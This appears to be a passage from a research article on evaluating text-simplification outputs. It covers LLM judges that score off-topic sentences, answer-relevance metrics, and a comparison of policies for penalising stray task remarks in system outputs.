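A language model can score an output without a reference. Marturi and Elwazzan had Llama 3.3 70B rate each generated sentence from 0 to 1 for spuriousness, overgeneralisation, contradiction and vagueness. Under their prompt, text is spurious if it is irrelevant to the source "even if technically true", which includes a correct definition of simplification. Because each sentence is rated separately, the on-topic sentences in a long document don't hide an off-topic one.

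The examples in the prompt resemble replacement more than task commentary, and none contains a remark about the answer or the task. In one, the source is about ranking financial market structures, the output is "We propose a new economic theory to manage inflation", and the spuriousness score is 1.0, the maximum.

With access to the source, the judge had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.76. Marturi and Elwazzan describe it as conservative but accurate. However, most of the test sentences had the spurious label, so flagging sentences at random would give a precision of 0.90. The published recall and AUROC imply that the judge flagged about 40% of the acceptable sentences. Since the labels come from the 10% rule, the test provides little evidence of whether the judge penalises topic shift.

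How a judge scores off-topic text probably depends heavily on the question it is given. A judge asked about false or unsupported scientific content, as in GPT-4o's detection prompt, has no clear reason to object to remarks about the answer. Asking whether each sentence conveys or explains something in the source would cover those remarks directly, along with most content carried over from an example.

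Answer-relevance scores, which developers use to evaluate question-answering systems, need a similar adjustment. One common method has a model write questions that the output would answer, then measures how similar they are to the user's question. In simplification, the closest equivalent to the user's question is the prompt, and topic shift is by definition related to part of the prompt. A definition of simplification is relevant to the instruction, and the drone output is relevant to the example, so the score should compare the output with the source alone.

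Researchers could test any judge simply and directly by adding off-topic text to good simplifications and measuring how much the score drops. They could add a preamble to some, a definition of simplification to others, and a detail from the prompt's example to the rest. They should use both short and long texts, because a judge that scores a whole document may fail to penalize a remark that it would penalize in a single sentence.

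### Choosing how to score it

An evaluator has to decide whether to remove stray text before scoring and how much to penalise it. Suppose system A's simplifications score 45 on average, but 10 of its 100 outputs also contain a remark about the task. System B's simplifications score 42, and none of its outputs has such a remark.

| Policy | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the remarks, then score | 45.0 | 42.0 |
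| Score the raw output, where a remark costs 1 point | 44.9 | 42.0 |
| Halve the score of an output with a remark | 42.75 | 42.0 |
| Give zero to an output with a remark | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| Remove the remarks and count them separately | 45.0, with remarks in 10% | 42.0, with remarks in 0% |

Removing remarks makes sense when the evaluator wants to know how well a model simplifies. If the organisers remove them, no team gains an advantage from having a better clean-up script. But a clean-up script may delete real content, and it can't repair an output that is entirely about the example.

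Scoring the raw output measures what a reader would receive, but a low score may then reflect a fault in the surrounding software. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026), which used language models to transform texts, found very high error rates for the Apriel family of models. One possible reason is that some of these models write out their reasoning first, then a marker, then the final answer. The benchmark's general clean-up program did not extract the answer, so the reasoning became part of the transformed text. Unusual settings and the use of compressed versions of the models may also have contributed.

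A score of zero is easy to justify for refusals and for outputs about the wrong document. It also suits systems that publish text unchecked, such as a program that prints patient leaflets. In most other settings, zero seems too harsh for a short preamble, because a good simplification with one removable line would get the same score as no simplification.

A partial penalty can reflect how much of the output is affected. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) offers a possible scale for translation. In "detached" overgenerations, almost none of the content is in the source; "partially detached" ones contain unsupported chunks, and "minimally detached" ones add only a couple of plausible words. But the amount of affected text is a poor measure of harm, since a single wrong participant count carried over from an example could mislead a reader far more than a long and obvious remark about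 simplification. Any fixed penalty is also somewhat arbitrary, and in the table above its size determines which system scores best.

Counting off-topic outputs separately avoids that choice and lets readers apply their own standards. *HTEB* reports separate rates for empty outputs, leaked reasoning and excessively long outputs. Because an output can have several of these errors, the benchmark also gives a total that counts each output at most once. Simplification researchers could do the same for task commentary, content from examples and refusals. But leaderboards usually sort by one number, so teams may ignore the other columns. This already happens to some extent at SimpleText, where the 2026 track still evaluated simplifications with SARI and treated overgeneration as a separate detection task.

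For most comparisons, it is probably best to score the cleaned text, count the stray text separately, and give a zero to any output with nothing usable left. Publishing the raw outputs would let others check the cleaning and try a different penalty.

Off-topic errors can be counted by sentence or by document. Counting sentences makes long and short texts easier to compare and shows a developer where the errors are. Counting documents is closer to a reader's experience, since one paragraph about drones can spoil an otherwise good medical summary. But longer documents have more chances to contain an error, so document rates are comparable only between systems that simplified the same texts.
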